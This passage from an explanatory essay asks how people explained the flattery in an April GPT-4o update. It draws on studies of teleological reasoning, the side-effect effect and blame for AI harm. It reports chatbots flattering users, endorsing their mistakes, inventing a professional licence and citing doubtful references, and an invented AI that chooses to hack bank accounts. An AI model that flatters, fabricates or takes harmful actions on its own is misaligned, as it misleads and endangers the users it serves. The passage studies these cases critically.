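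Whom participants blamed depended heavily on the scenario. When the chatbot invented a professional licence, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supplied doubtful academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In the scenario about excessive flattery, 6 blamed the user for believing it, but Shi and colleagues do not give the other counts.

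Shi and colleagues also found that people who noticed a behaviour and thought it deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design, while people who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. So the explanation someone gives for flattery may partly reflect how they perceived it. This could be one reason the angriest people in April were surest that OpenAI had intended the flattery, though Shi and colleagues did not study the April update. The interviewers also asked who was responsible, and that wording makes people less likely to name a training process.

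Some participants took flattering replies as attempts to persuade them, while others insisted that the system was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the chatbot had no inner life but still described its replies in ways that implied care or disappointment. Much of the "eager to please" language in the press may come from people like these, who talk about a chatbot's wishes without believing it has any.

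Many users do not notice flattery, so they never try to explain it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which was much more likely to endorse their mistakes. The students did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot, yet rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The chatbots differed in how readily they agreed, not in gushing praise, which is easier to spot. Even so, public explanations of sycophancy come only from people who noticed it, and they may differ from other users.

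### Whether people see purposes too readily

Promiscuous teleology is the tendency to explain things by a purpose even where none exists. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen introduced the term in the late 1990s. In one of her experiments, she asked schoolchildren why some rocks were pointy. Many preferred the explanation that the points kept animals from sitting on the rocks over the explanation that bits of material had piled up over a long time. Children showed this preference until about age nine or ten, while adults mostly chose the physical explanation.

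Adults may suppress the tendency rather than outgrow it. In a 2009 study by Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset, students judged whether explanations were correct, some of them under time pressure. Those who had to hurry accepted more false explanations based on purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They did not accept more false physical explanations, so haste had not simply made them careless. Kelemen and colleagues later found the same effect in professional physical scientists, although the scientists accepted fewer such explanations overall.

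People who thought OpenAI flattered them on purpose had more reason to look for a purpose than the children did, because people designed ChatGPT and nobody designed the rocks. A product's features usually are there for a reason. The flattery may even have had a function of a kind, if it spread through training because users liked it. But critics risked assuming that OpenAI had put the flattery there because it was useful to the company. People reading screenshots on a weekend in April had little time and no information about the training, and Kelemen's results suggest that people in those conditions would quickly think of a purpose. However, her participants judged explanations of things like rocks and the sun, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on software.

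### Judging side effects intentional

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a different influence on judgements of purpose. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. The chairman knows the programme will also affect the environment but says he cares only about profit. Half the participants read that the programme would harm the environment, and half that it would help. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments, gives the results.

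| Story | People in each group | Called the harmful side effect intentional | Called the helpful side effect intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chairman's business programme | 39 | 82% | 23% |
| A lieutenant's order, which puts soldiers in danger or takes them out of it | 21 | 77% | 30% |

The chairman's attitude was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the side effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a later experiment by Zucchelli and colleagues in which people gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47. The same paper found little sign of this bias in pre-trained language models and a stronger one after fine-tuning. Asking a chatbot whether OpenAI meant the flattery would therefore not avoid the bias.

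Researchers disagree about why people judge an act intentional. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) presents the view that people who see suffering infer that someone intended it, and infer more intention the worse the outcome. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports a rival account from Uttich and Lombrozo, who argue that the judgment depends on whether the act breaks a norm, moral or otherwise. The GPT-4o case doesn't show which account is right. The flattery hurt some people and also broke OpenAI's published rule, so both accounts predict that the public would tend to call it intentional.

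If people do infer more intention when harm is greater, they should have become more likely to call the flattery deliberate as the known harm grew. In April, when much of the material was comic, the technology press described the flattery as a side effect and a bug. By the end of the year, after reports of deaths, lawyers were alleging deliberate design. This shift fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because reporters had also learned much more about the launch by then, and plaintiffs' lawyers have their own reasons to allege intent.

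Knobe's result also shows that a dispute over whether OpenAI "meant it" can be partly about words. The chairman was not trying to harm the environment, so he did not intend the harm in the sense of developer intent. Most of Knobe's participants still called the harm intentional, perhaps because he knew about it and did not care. A critic who says that OpenAI flattered people on purpose may mean only that OpenAI knew and did not care. This accusation is weaker than saying that OpenAI planned to flatter people, but it still has to be proved, because the public record does not show whether the people who approved HH understood the warning they received.

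### Dividing the blame between a company and its AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how people explain harm done by an AI system. All five used an invented story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to make money and it chooses the hacking itself. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses on a scale of 0 to 100, giving the AI 80 and the user 42. In a later experiment, where the user had ordered the hacking, the AI received 62 and the user 82. People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful act, and 26% of the written explanations in the first experiment referred to intent or foreseeability.

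The fourth experiment added the company that built the system, in two versions. In one, its security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the AI anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, it had never run the tests. Participants rated the company a strong cause in both, and its ratings for causality and blame did not differ significantly between the two. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking in the first version but only asked for money in the second. If the public judges OpenAI in the same way, its blame may depend little on whether staff noticed HH's flattery and were overruled or OpenAI had no test for a problem it could have foreseen, even though that difference is important for judging what OpenAI intended.

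Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when the company was included, but their judgement of the AI barely changed. So people do not seem to divide a fixed amount of blame between a company and its AI, which may be why the same article could describe both a cunning chatbot and a company that had made a mistake. However, the participants knew from the story who had chosen what, which is disputed in the GPT-4o case.

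The press reports and the forum post are direct evidence of what some people said at the time, and the Reddit study is direct evidence about ChatGPT users some months later. None of the experiments used the April update, so the idea that promiscuous teleology or the side-effect effect shaped people's explanations of the flattery is an inference from studies of rocks, chairmen and bank accounts.

Someone could test this fairly easily by adapting Knobe's story. One group would read about an executive who learns that a new version of a chatbot brings more people back but also flatters them. He says he cares only about how many return, and releases it. Another group would read the same story, except that the new chatbot is more candid than the old one. If people called the flattery intentional and the candour accidental, whether the side effect was good or bad would be influencing their verdict.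 A third group should read that nobody told the executive about the flattery, because that may be what happened with HH.
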